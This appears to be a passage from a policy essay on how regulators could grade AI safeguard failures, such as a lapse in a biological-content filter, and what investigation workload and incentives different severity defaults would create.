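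The grading scheme would help with weaknesses shared by several safeguards only if it required inspectors to count those safeguards as one layer until the company showed that they fail independently. It wouldn't help anyone find an unnoticed fault. Anthropic's contractor platforms had no biological filters for eleven months, and a stricter grade would have made no difference until somebody discovered the gap.

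The most obvious problem is that too many events would get the top grade, which would cause the same overload as reporting every near miss. Suppose a company has 100 safeguard failures a year, of which five are actually serious, and each top-grade event takes an investigation team two weeks. Investigating the five would take ten team-weeks. If the default put all 100 in the top grade, investigating them would take 200 team-weeks, which would keep about four teams busy all year.

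A company that had to withdraw its chatbot after every brief filter fault would also interrupt the work of many people who had no interest in weapons. Some users might move to a model with weaker safeguards, which could increase the risk the default was supposed to reduce.

A harsh default could also discourage companies from looking for faults. An engineer who expects every discovered outage to shut down a product has a reason not to check old logs. Regulators could reduce this problem by being more lenient about faults that a company finds and reports itself, while punishing concealment separately.

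It would be better to limit the default to cases where mass deaths are a credible outcome and a main safeguard has failed. In the filter case, the company would start at "extreme" and could get the grade lowered to "substantial" by showing that the model's own refusals had held up against current jailbreaks. Someone outside the company should check that evidence.

The company should also search the ten days of conversations for requests that the filter would have blocked. If the search would catch 90% of dangerous conversations and finds none, the chance that one took place falls to roughly a tenth of what it was. This could justify ending the investigation sooner, but it wouldn't change the grade of the outage, just as the clean result of the late test didn't reduce the risk of the delay to zero.
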